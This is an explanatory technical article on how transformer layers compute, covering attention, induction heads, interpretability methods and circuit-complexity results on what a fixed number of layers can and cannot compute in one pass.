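# Transformer layers and general reasoning: what the structure of the model does and does not imply

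## What does a transformer layer do, and what does stacking layers add?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text and scores every candidate for the next piece of text. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and almost all current language models use some version of it, including OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Its central part is a stack of layers that have the same structure but different weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. Text goes through the layers in a fixed order, and a standard model uses the same number of layers for a greeting as for a hard riddle.

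People often cite this fixed stack of layers when arguing about how far language models can reason. Some infer from it that a model can only match surface patterns. Others reply that many layers in a row are exactly what multi-step reasoning needs. Both inferences depend on what a layer computes and what a second layer can do that the first cannot.

### From a sentence to a row of vectors

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates pattern copying with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A program called the tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. If each word here is one token, the text has nine tokens, including the full stop, and a good model should rank "sat" high among the candidates for the tenth.

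For each token in its vocabulary the model holds a vector, that is, a list of numbers. This is the token's embedding. In the version that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) set out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of theoretical results, the model adds a second vector that depends only on the position. The "cat" in second place and the "cat" in ninth place therefore start out similar but not identical. (Some models bring position in later, during attention.)

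The result is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Nine tokens give nine streams. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays there for any later layer to use, unless a layer in between cancels it. The stream's width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

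### Inside one layer

Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between positions, and the feed-forward sublayer (also MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on each position alone. In a pre-normalisation transformer, the usual design today, a step that rescales each vector to a standard size comes before each part. Write hₗ for the state of all the streams as they enter layer l. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the update as four equations:

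aₗ = Attentionₗ(Norm(hₗ))

ĥₗ = hₗ + aₗ

mₗ = MLPₗ(Norm(ĥₗ))

hₗ₊₁ = ĥₗ + mₗ

Each sublayer takes a normalised copy of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream itself, which is never rescaled. The final state is therefore the sum of the embeddings and every sublayer's output.

Attention needs a closer look, because it is the only place where one token's stream can affect another's. Each attention sublayer contains several attention heads, which copy information from some token positions to others. A head has three learned matrices that turn the normalised vector at each position into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head multiplies the query at i with the key at each position j, entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key:

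sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Softmax then exponentiates each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that sum to one. These weights, which come from the queries and keys, determine how much information the head takes from each position. The head uses them to average the values, which contain the information to be moved, and a fourth matrix maps the average back to the width of the residual stream.

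Models that generate text are decoders, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A mask enforces this by setting every score for a later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. The model is trained to predict the next token at every position of a text at once, so without the mask it could copy each token from the next position instead of learning to predict it.

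As an example with invented numbers, suppose keys have four entries, so the divisor is 2, and the query at "sat" is (1, 2, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| cat | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| sat | (0, 1, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| on | (3, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | −∞ (mask) | 0 | 0 |

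If the values are (10, 0, 0, 0) for "The", (0, 10, 0, 0) for "cat" and (0, 0, 10, 0) for "sat", the weighted average is (0.9, 6.7, 2.4, 0). Two thirds of what the head adds at "sat" comes from "cat", as one would expect from a head that links verbs to their subjects. The word "on" has the best-matching key and would get 64% of the weight if the mask did not remove it.

All the heads in a layer do this in parallel, each with its own matrices and often with vectors of only 64 or 128 entries, and the layer adds their results together. The feed-forward sublayer then takes each position's vector x and computes W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate vector, ReLU(W₁x + b₁), typically has four times as many entries as x. Elhage and colleagues estimate that feed-forward sublayers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they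 report much less success in explaining these sublayers than in explaining attention. Accounts of what layers do, including the one that follows, therefore focus more on attention.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the normalised vector at the final position by an output matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A selection rule then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. The token is added to the end of the text, and the process starts again from the first layer.

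### What the second layer makes possible

To find out what depth contributes, Elhage and colleagues began with toy transformers that had at most two layers and no feed-forward sublayers.

With zero layers, a transformer can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer adds rules that involve an earlier token. For example, if "keep" occurred earlier and the present token is "in", the layer can raise the score of "mind". As a side effect, a single head that raises the score of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the score of "keep … in bay", because where the head attends and how the attended token affects the output are separate factors that the head cannot adjust jointly.

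A single layer also fails on the cat example. At the ninth position, the useful token to attend to is the "sat" at position three, because it followed the earlier "cat". But in the first layer, the key at that position is computed only from "sat" and its position, so it has no information about the preceding "cat" for the query to match.

With two layers, the job becomes easy. At every position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous position and copies its contents. The stream at position three then holds both "sat" and the information that "cat" came before it. A second-layer head can use that information in its key at position three. The query at position nine, which encodes "cat", matches that key, and nearly all the attention weight goes to position three. The value there carries "sat", so the head raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

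Elhage and colleagues named the second-layer head an induction head. In a text of the form "A B … A", it predicts "B", whatever A and B are. They fed their model a repeating sequence of random tokens, where no knowledge of English could help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. This is good evidence that the heads carry out a small algorithm rather than rely on a table of familiar word pairs. It also shows that stacking layers lets the result of one lookup determine where the next lookup goes. Elhage and colleagues point out that without this composition, a two-layer model would just be a one-layer model with more heads.

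A single layer can solve the induction heads task, but its size must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text, n. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, measuring size as h × m × p, the number of heads times the embedding width times the bits of numerical precision.

The proof uses a problem from communication theory. Alice holds a string of k bits, Bob holds a number between 1 and k, and after one message from Alice, Bob must name the bit at that position. Alice does not know which bit Bob needs, so she has to send at least k bits. The two inputs can be combined into one text, with Alice's bits at every second position and Bob's tokens in between: a question mark just before the bit he wants, zeros everywhere else, and another question mark at the end. By the induction rule, the correct continuation is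 the bit Bob needs. In a one-layer transformer, Alice's tokens influence the final position only through a few subtotals in each head's weighted average. She could send Bob those subtotals in a number of bits proportional to h × m × p, and he could work out the rest. If a small enough transformer could always give the correct continuation, her message would be shorter than k bits, which is impossible.

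The argument does not apply to two layers, which can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision that grows as the logarithm of n. When a text grows from a thousand tokens to a million, the bound for one layer rises a thousandfold, while the precision that two layers need roughly doubles. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) later proved that two layers can also represent versions of the task in which the last several tokens must match. Earlier constructions with one head per layer had used three layers for this. Single layers of fixed size also fail at checking whether brackets balance, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of such constructions.

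### What weights could do, and what training finds

These theorems are about expressivity, which is what some setting of a model's weights could compute, whether or not training finds that setting. Learnability is what a model comes to compute when trained on realistic data. If no setting of the weights solves a task, no amount of training will help, but training may also miss a setting that does solve it. The theorems also describe idealised models. Kolaitis and Sengupta, for instance, leave normalisation out of their layer equations and warn that normalisation can change expressivity drastically, depending on how one models it.

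For induction, training results match the theory. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Alberto Bietti and colleagues, who had difficulty training one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tracks the learning process. Accuracy jumped to 99.99% as the induction circuit formed. When the experimenters then cut the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output, but left intact what those heads supply to the second layer, accuracy fell only to 99.98%. By the end of training, the first-layer heads mattered almost entirely through what they supplied to the second layer, although they had contributed to the output directly earlier in training.

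### Tools for studying hidden states

Elhage and colleagues could identify an algorithm from the weights of a toy model. This is rarely feasible in larger models, so researchers instead study hidden states, which are the vectors in the residual stream partway through a forward pass.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a hidden state, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains that information, but the model may not use it.

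The logit lens applies the model's own output step to a middle layer. It takes hₗ and computes softmax(Norm(hₗ) · W), where W is the output matrix, as though layer l were the last. This gives a ranking of tokens at every layer, which shows how the prediction develops. The method assumes that middle layers encode information in the same coordinates as the final layer, but often they do not. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model, whereas a version with a learned correction for each layer did. A newer method, the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures how a small change at one layer shifts the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts. It works at earlier layers than the logit lens, but its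 readings are still mostly noise in the first third or so of the model. An unreadable early layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer does nothing.

In a causal intervention, experimenters change a hidden state during a pass and observe how the output changes. They may replace a head's output with zeros or with its average (an ablation), skip layer s by setting hₛ₊₁ equal to hₛ, or swap one concept's representation for another's. This gives the best evidence of the three that a model uses a particular component or representation. It needs a control, since damage anywhere in a network can worsen performance.

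*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the role of induction heads by zeroing all of them in three models that were predicting synthetic token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then performed at chance, and the one with 3 billion did far worse than before, though still better than chance. As a control, the paper zeroed an equal number of other heads, chosen at random, which made little difference.

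Olsson and colleagues had made a much larger claim in 2022, proposing that induction heads, in a looser form that matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn from the text in front of it without any change to its weights, and they measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They studied 34 transformers over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In-context learning appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the same period in which induction heads formed. For large models, they called their evidence correlational.

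*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes a whole task, such as "give the opposite word". The researchers gave 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, ten worked examples of a task and then a new case. Removing function vector heads did serious damage. Removing induction heads also seemed to hurt, but some of them scored highly as function vector heads too. When the researchers spared the top function vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt performance about as little as removing random heads. On the older measure of in-context learning, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token and the 50th, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models, so the two groups of researchers had used one name for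 different things. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same split in three further models.

Induction heads remain the clearest case of two layers composing a computation, and their role in continuing repeated patterns is well established. They no longer plausibly explain how large models learn tasks from examples in general, but they may play a part in how that ability develops during training. Yin and Steinhardt observed that many function vector heads start out as induction heads.

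### Counting the steps in one pass

An induction head takes two attention steps in sequence, because the second depends on the result of the first. A single pass, one run of the input through all L layers, allows at most L sequential attention steps. Within a layer, all positions update at once using only the previous layer's output, so heads in the same layer can make lookups in parallel but cannot use each other's results. A longer text adds positions, and with them parallel work, but no more sequential steps. GPT-3 performs 96 attention steps in sequence before producing its scores, whether it reads nine tokens or two thousand. Complexity theorists have used this limit to prove results about what a single pass cannot compute.

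A layer is a loose unit of serial computation. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead break the computation into elementary operations on one or two numbers and measure the longest chain. By this measure, the length of the text matters a little, because averaging over T positions involves a sum, and adding T numbers in pairs takes about log₂ T rounds. For L layers of width D, the chain grows as L × (log T + log D). For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, their upper bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T steps, or 11,662 at the maximum text length. The text length contributes 340 of those steps, about 3%.

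In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) apply a similar measure across open models and find that it closely tracks the number of layers. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 is an exception because some of its layers are recurrent. Instead of using ordinary attention, these layers carry a state from token to token, so the chain of steps can lengthen with the text. The count of L steps holds for attention, but a model that also uses other components needs its own calculation.

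Frontier models have hardly grown deeper in years. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) puts them at around 100 layers, close to GPT-3. Vegesna and Dahal advocate deeper networks, which may bias their estimate, but Sheffield and colleagues also find that depth in open models has grown only slowly. There is less evidence for closed models. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who placed the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The number of stored layers may also understate the depth of a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times in one pass and so multiplies its steps by the number of loops.

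A transformer can perform more sequential steps when it generates text than it can in a single pass, because it runs all L layers once per token and feeds each new token into the next pass. Generating N tokens therefore allows up to N × L attention steps in sequence. In an ordinary transformer, however, only the chosen token is passed from the top layer back to the bottom. This makes chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes and then reads back before it answers, important for problems that need more steps than one pass provides.

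### What counts as general reasoning

The number of steps in one pass limits how long a chain of inference that pass can hold. How well and how broadly a model reasons is a separate question, and people who disagree about it often have different abilities in mind. A workable definition of general reasoning ability is the ability to draw correct multi-step conclusions across many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. The definition includes unfamiliar problems in order to exclude memorised answers. The number of layers bears most directly on the "multi-step" part.

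Authors who write about general intelligence often mean something different, such as breadth of skill, where a system is more general if it does well at more kinds of tasks. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, instead defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring new skills, relative to what a system already knows and how much practice it has had. By his standard, a system that solves a puzzle after training on a million similar ones has shown less intelligence than one that solves it after training on three.

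The two readings can lead to different conclusions from the same result. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. On the first reading, these scores are enough to show a large gain in skill. On Chollet's, we would also need to know how much Astra was trained on similar puzzles.

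## What can a fixed number of layers not compute in one pass?

A single pass allows at most L attention steps in sequence, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers should eventually fail at problems that need more and more steps as the input grows. To prove such limits, theorists compare the transformer with the Boolean circuit, a much simpler device that they have studied for decades.

### Circuits and three classes of problems

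A circuit sends a string of bits through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. Wires run only forwards. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and its size is the total number of gates. Gates at the same level work at the same time, so depth corresponds roughly to time and size to hardware.

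For example, (x AND y) OR (x AND z) OR (y AND z) outputs 1 if at least two of the three bits are 1. This circuit has four gates and a depth of two.

Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. The important measure is how size and depth grow with n. Without a limit on size, a circuit of depth three could solve any problem, because it could contain a lookup table with one row for every possible input. Such a table has 2ⁿ rows, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 bits. The three classes below therefore allow only polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

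AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The three-bit circuit above computes a majority, but the same design for 40 bits needs an AND gate for every group of 21 bits, about 131 billion in all. Furst, Saxe and Sipser showed in 1984 that majority is not in AC0, so TC0 contains problems that AC0 does not.

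In NC1, depth may grow with the logarithm of n, but each gate takes at most two inputs. A tree of such gates can count n bits, so NC1 circuits can compute anything that majority gates can. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, and TC0 lies within NC1 (surveyed in Yuan, Sun and colleagues, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, 2026). Whether TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1 is an open problem.

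A constant-depth circuit can add long numbers. People add column by column, and each carry has to wait for the one before, but a circuit can work out all the carries at once. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. The circuit can check these conditions in parallel, so addition is in AC0. Yuan and colleagues mistakenly list multi-digit addition among the tasks that a fixed number of layers cannot perform. When a language model gets a long sum wrong, the cause must be something other than its fixed number of layers.

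### Why a fixed stack stays within TC0

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves the main bound, which is that TC0 circuits can reproduce anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision computes in one pass. Logarithmic precision means that the vector at each position takes up at most c · log₂ n bits for a text of n tokens, where c is a constant. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20.

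The proof uses lookup tables again, this time on small inputs. A table for c · log₂ n bits has only nᶜ rows, which is a polynomial number. Any function of that few bits, however complicated, therefore fits into a circuit of depth three and polynomial size. Merrill and Sabharwal go through an attention layer step by step:

1. The score for a pair of positions depends on two short vectors, so a table of depth 3 can supply it. The circuit does this for all pairs at once.
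2. Softmax needs the sum of n such scores. Majority gates can add n short numbers in some constant depth s.
3. Dividing each score by that sum and multiplying by the vector it weights takes another table of depth 3.
4. Adding up the n weighted vectors takes depth s again.
5. The feed-forward sublayer, the normalisation and the addition to the residual stream all work on one position at a time, so a final table of depth 3 covers them.

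One layer thus needs a circuit of depth 9 + 2s. The embeddings add another 3, so a model with L layers needs a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)L. A longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

Since the tables can hold any function, the proof hardly depends on how attention computes its scores or what the feed-forward sublayer does. The bound would still hold with a new activation function or a different scoring rule. Processing all positions in parallel makes it practical to train transformers at a massive scale, but Merrill and Sabharwal suspect a general trade-off, in which any architecture that does this has similar limits.

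If the circuits for different input lengths could be unrelated, someone could build the right answers into each one, even for questions that no computer program can decide. Theorists therefore require a family of circuits to be uniform, which means that one simple program can print the circuit for any length n. Merrill and Sabharwal show that their family meets this requirement, using a program whose memory grows only with log n.

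Numerical precision matters more than most other details. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with a constant number of bits per number can compute only functions in AC0. This limit is partly an artefact of rounding. When a text of n tokens is long enough, an attention weight of 1/n rounds to zero, so a head can no longer spread its attention evenly. At the other extreme, some early proofs that transformers can run any computer program relied on numbers with infinitely many digits. Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number. At practical text lengths, this is closer to assuming that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text length than to either extreme.

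*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bound is also tight when the input is padded with up to a polynomial number of filler tokens, which give the model more positions to work with in parallel. With logarithmic precision, such transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Making the vectors wider or the numbers more precise does not expand this set of problems, but letting the number of layers grow with the input does.

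### Multiplying a long list of permutations

The standard candidate for a problem outside TC0 is multiplying n permutations of five objects. This means starting with five different objects in five places and finding where each one ends up after a sequence of n rearrangements. Following five people through a story in which they keep exchanging seats has the same structure.

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits can translate every problem in NC1 into such a list. If TC0 circuits could multiply these permutations, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. So if TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision can solve the task in one pass for lists of every length.

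Five is the smallest number of objects for which the problem can't be broken into stages that only require counting. With two objects, each rearrangement either swaps them or leaves them alone, so the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which majority gates can find by counting. With three or four objects, the order of the moves matters, but the problem can still be broken into counting stages.

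The limit depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, which is unproved. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta described it as open whether TC0 equals even P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. P contains NC1, so a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would also have shown that TC0 and P differ. Most complexity theorists expect the classes to differ, and conjectures of this kind may now be settled sooner than they used to be. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about circuits that add and multiply, and OpenAI proved a lower bound on how much computation matrix multiplication takes, as described in the Computational Complexity blog post *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). Both results concern arithmetic circuits, and neither separates TC0 from NC1.

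### Combining in pairs

Even if the conjecture is true, a fixed stack of layers fails only beyond some length, and that length can be large because permutations need not be multiplied from left to right. For example, eight moves might each swap two neighbouring places: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and then the same four again. Working through them in order takes seven multiplications, and each one after the first needs the previous result.

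We can instead combine neighbouring permutations. Together, the first two swaps send the object in place 1 to place 3, the object in place 2 to place 1, and the object in place 3 to place 2, and leave the last two objects where they are. We write this combined permutation as 31245.

| Round | Results | Multiplications, all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31245, 12534, 31245, 12534 | 4 |
| 2 | 51234, 51234 | 2 |
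| 3 | 45123 | 1 |

This still takes seven multiplications, but only three rounds. The object that began in place 1 ends in place 4, as it does when we follow it through the eight swaps. Each further round doubles the length of the list the method can handle, so 1,024 permutations take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned this scheme into a transformer. Their result covers all regular languages, which are the yes-or-no questions about a string that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can answer by reading the string once. (For five objects, 120 states are enough, one for each arrangement.) A string of n tokens needs at most 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each doubling of the length thus costs four layers. By this formula 32 layers are enough for 64 tokens, and 80 layers for 262,144.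 With 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3, the figure is about 4.2 million. (Merrill and Sabharwal's own introduction gives 107 tokens for 32 layers, but that ignores the rounding.)

The same idea works for graph connectivity, the question of whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. One example is checking whether a chain of if–then links leads from a premise to a conclusion. The transformer first records which pairs of points have a direct link. In each round, it then connects point i to point j if it has already found paths from i to some midpoint k and from k to j. This doubles the length of the paths it can detect. The method takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points, so 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers can handle about two billion.

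The second figure has little bearing on real models, though. The construction needs n³ filler tokens, one for each combination of i, k and j. That is about two million for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for two billion, so a model would run out of memory long before depth became the limit. The construction also needs some unmasked attention heads, which ordinary text-generating models do not have.

If depth can grow with the logarithm of the text length, a transformer can solve both problems at every length. Extra width is a poor substitute for this extra depth, since Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the text length. Reasoning from rules with several premises, such as "if A and B, then C", is harder than following simple chains. Transformers of logarithmic depth cannot solve this harder problem in general unless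 every problem in P has a fast parallel solution, which few theorists believe.

To see whether training finds such solutions, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 permutations of five objects. They used only the 60 even permutations, which are already as hard as the full set. After each permutation, the model had to give the combined result so far. They measured the furthest position at which accuracy was still at least 95% in the best of several training runs.

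In one series, with a width of 512 and 6 to 24 layers, doubling the length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the formula. In the other, with six layers and widths from 128 to 1,024, doubling the width added only about seven permutations. According to the fitted curves, 24 layers at width 512 can handle roughly 310 permutations, and six layers at width 1,024 about 30. The formula guarantees only 16 permutations for 24 layers, so the trained models did much better than the construction. However, the 95% threshold is more lenient than the theorem, which requires a correct answer every time.

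### Following a chain of lookups

The induction heads task requires a single lookup. In its k-hop version, the model has to repeat the lookup k times, starting each time from the token that the previous lookup returned. In the text "b a e b c a b e b d e a", the last token is "a". The previous "a" was followed by "b", and the last "b" before that "b" was followed by "c", so the two-hop answer is "c".

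If each layer performed one hop, k hops would take about k layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) constructs a transformer that needs only ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Every position first finds its one-hop target. In the next layer, each position looks up its target's target, which is its own two-hop target. The layer after that gives the four-hop target, and so on. The limit of L attention steps in sequence still holds, but earlier positions work out parts of the chain before the last position needs them.

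Sanford and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. They trained transformers with two to six layers on texts of 100 tokens, with k between 0 and 16. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for 8, and six for 16. The attention patterns also closely matched the intermediate targets in the construction, which is better evidence than accuracy alone that the models had learned the doubling method.

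*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates the longest chain that L attention layers can follow under somewhat different assumptions. The text lists links such as "1 leads to 2" and "2 leads to 3", and attention can match either neighbouring positions or equal tokens. The limit is then between 2ᴸ⁻¹ − 1 and (3ᴸ⁻¹ − 1)/2 steps, depending on the order of the links, which is 31 to 121 steps for six layers. The lower figure agrees with Sanford and colleagues' formula, in which six layers are also enough for 31 hops. The higher figure is possible because a position in the middle of a chain can add a piece from each side in the same layer, which triples the length of chain it holds.

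Transformers probably can't do k-hop lookup with far fewer than log k layers, but the evidence is again conditional. Sanford and colleagues show that a network of many computers, each with a small memory, can simulate a transformer in a number of communication rounds proportional to its depth. They then rely on a conjecture that such a network needs a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points. If the conjecture is right, k-hop lookup needs depth of order log k, at least when k is large and the model is narrower than about k.

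The parallel shortcut also gives transformers an advantage over older designs. A recurrent network, which reads the text in order and carries a summary forward, needs either at least k layers or a width proportional to N/k⁶ for a text of N tokens.

### A limit that needs no conjecture

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* and *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) both prove limits on single-layer transformers without relying on an unproved conjecture. The limit in the second paper concerns applying one function to the result of another. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) later gave the first such proof for deeper models.

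Their task is a chain of L lookup tables, z₁ to z_L. The first lookup gives i₁ = z₁(i₀). Each later one uses the previous result together with a number from a query w:

iₗ₊₁ = zₗ₊₁(wₗ, iₗ)

The text gives the tables in reverse order, with z_L first and the query at the end. The doubling trick fails with this order. The mask keeps information about the query from reaching the positions that hold the tables, so those positions cannot select the combinations the query needs, and there are too many to compute them all in advance. The model therefore has to follow the chain at the end of the text.

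Chen and colleagues prove that L layers can do this only if the model's width grows as some power of the text length n. With L + 1 layers, a width that grows as a power of log n is enough, which is exponentially smaller. Without the mask, every position could attend to the query, and a number of layers proportional to log L would be enough.

The proof extends the game between Alice and Bob from two players to L + 2. Each player holds one part of the text, and each layer is one round of messages, with the message length depending on the model's width. Players with earlier parts of the text can answer questions from players with later parts, but must then forget that they were asked, as the mask requires. After each round, Chen and colleagues find a large set of possible tables that would all have produced the same messages. If such a set still contains tables with different answers after L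 rounds, the last player cannot always answer correctly. The proof depends on the players forgetting the questions. A comparable proof for transformers without a mask would bring a breakthrough on circuits that theorists have not yet achieved.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) adapts this argument to models that mix full attention with linear attention, which takes less computation and does not compare every pair of tokens. For long enough texts, L − 1 full attention layers are too few to compose L functions, even with 2^(3L²) linear layers after each of them. The limit on this task therefore depends on the number of full attention layers, not just the total number of layers.

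The theorem is very weak as a statement about real models. The bound applies only when the width, defined here as the number of heads times their dimension times the bits of precision, is at most n to the power 1/16ᴸ. For two layers, this limit is the 256th root of n, which is about 1.06 for a text of a million tokens. Any usable transformer is wider than that. The theorem shows that depth can be irreplaceable, but it does not identify a task of practical size at which an existing model must fail.

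### Programs that count

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) makes a sharper prediction. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs count the positions so far that meet some condition and compare the counts. To check whether brackets balance, for example, a program first checks that there are as many closing as opening brackets. It then counts the positions at which the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, and checks that this count is zero. The second check puts one count inside another, so the program has depth two.

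Yang and colleagues prove that C-RASP programs of depth k can solve exactly the same problems as k-layer transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside the attention sums. This exception keeps attention weights from rounding to zero. So if no C-RASP program of depth k can solve a problem, no k-layer transformer of this kind can solve it either.

The language Lₖ contains the strings made of exactly k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a, so "aabbba" belongs to L₃. Programs of depth k can recognise Lₖ, but programs of depth k − 1 cannot.

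The proof removes one level of counting at a time. A string can be drawn as a path on a grid that moves right for each a and up for each b. An innermost comparison, such as "at least twice as many a's as b's so far", divides the grid along a straight line. A program contains finitely many of these lines, so a large enough grid has a big rectangle that none of them crosses. While the path stays inside that rectangle, each of those comparisons always gives the same result. Replacing them with constants makes the program one level shallower. Repeating this leaves a program of depth one, which cannot detect the order of the letters within the remaining rectangle. But the number of blocks depends on that order, so the program gives the wrong answer for some string.

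This result also needs no conjecture. It applies to models that use one set of weights for every text length, whereas the bounds from Chen and colleagues and Sanford and colleagues allow different weights for different lengths. This makes the result more relevant to whether a trained model can handle longer inputs than those it was trained on.

Yang and colleagues tested this by training transformers with one to ten layers on strings of 201 to 250 letters and testing them on strings of up to 400. At every letter, the model had to indicate whether the string could end there, and a string counted as correct only if all of these answers were right. For this slightly easier version of the task, the theory predicts that Lₖ needs k − 2 layers.

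| Language | Layers predicted | Accuracy with that many | Accuracy with one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₄ | 2 | 100% | 22% |
| L₅ | 3 | 100% | 51% |
| L₆ | 4 | 100% | 37% |
| L₇ | 5 | 100% | 49% |
| L₈ | 6 | 95% | 75% |
| L₉ | 7 | 95% | 66% |
| L₁₀ | 8 | 96% | 77% |
| L₁₁ | 9 | 96% | 31% |
| L₁₂ | 10 | 62% | 27% |

The prediction is good up to L₁₁ for a theory with no adjustable constants. However, the models had no positional encodings, which nearly all language models have. Yang and colleagues prove a similar hierarchy for several common encodings, using a different family of languages, but they expect the failures to appear only on extremely long inputs.

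### What the theorems leave open

Most of these limits describe what happens as inputs grow without bound. For any fixed input length, the TC0 bound rules out nothing, because a large enough lookup table can hold all the answers. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers may easily solve the hard problems when inputs are short. How short depends on constants that the theorems mostly leave unspecified, and the doubling constructions suggest that for some problems, inputs well over a thousand tokens could be short enough. This matters to anyone who uses the theorems as evidence against general intelligence in language models.

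The theorems also concern worst cases, because a model computes a function in their sense only if it is right on every input. In the table above, five layers are in theory too few for eight-block strings, but a trained five-layer model got 75% of the test strings completely right. A user might well say that such a model can do the task, but unreliably.

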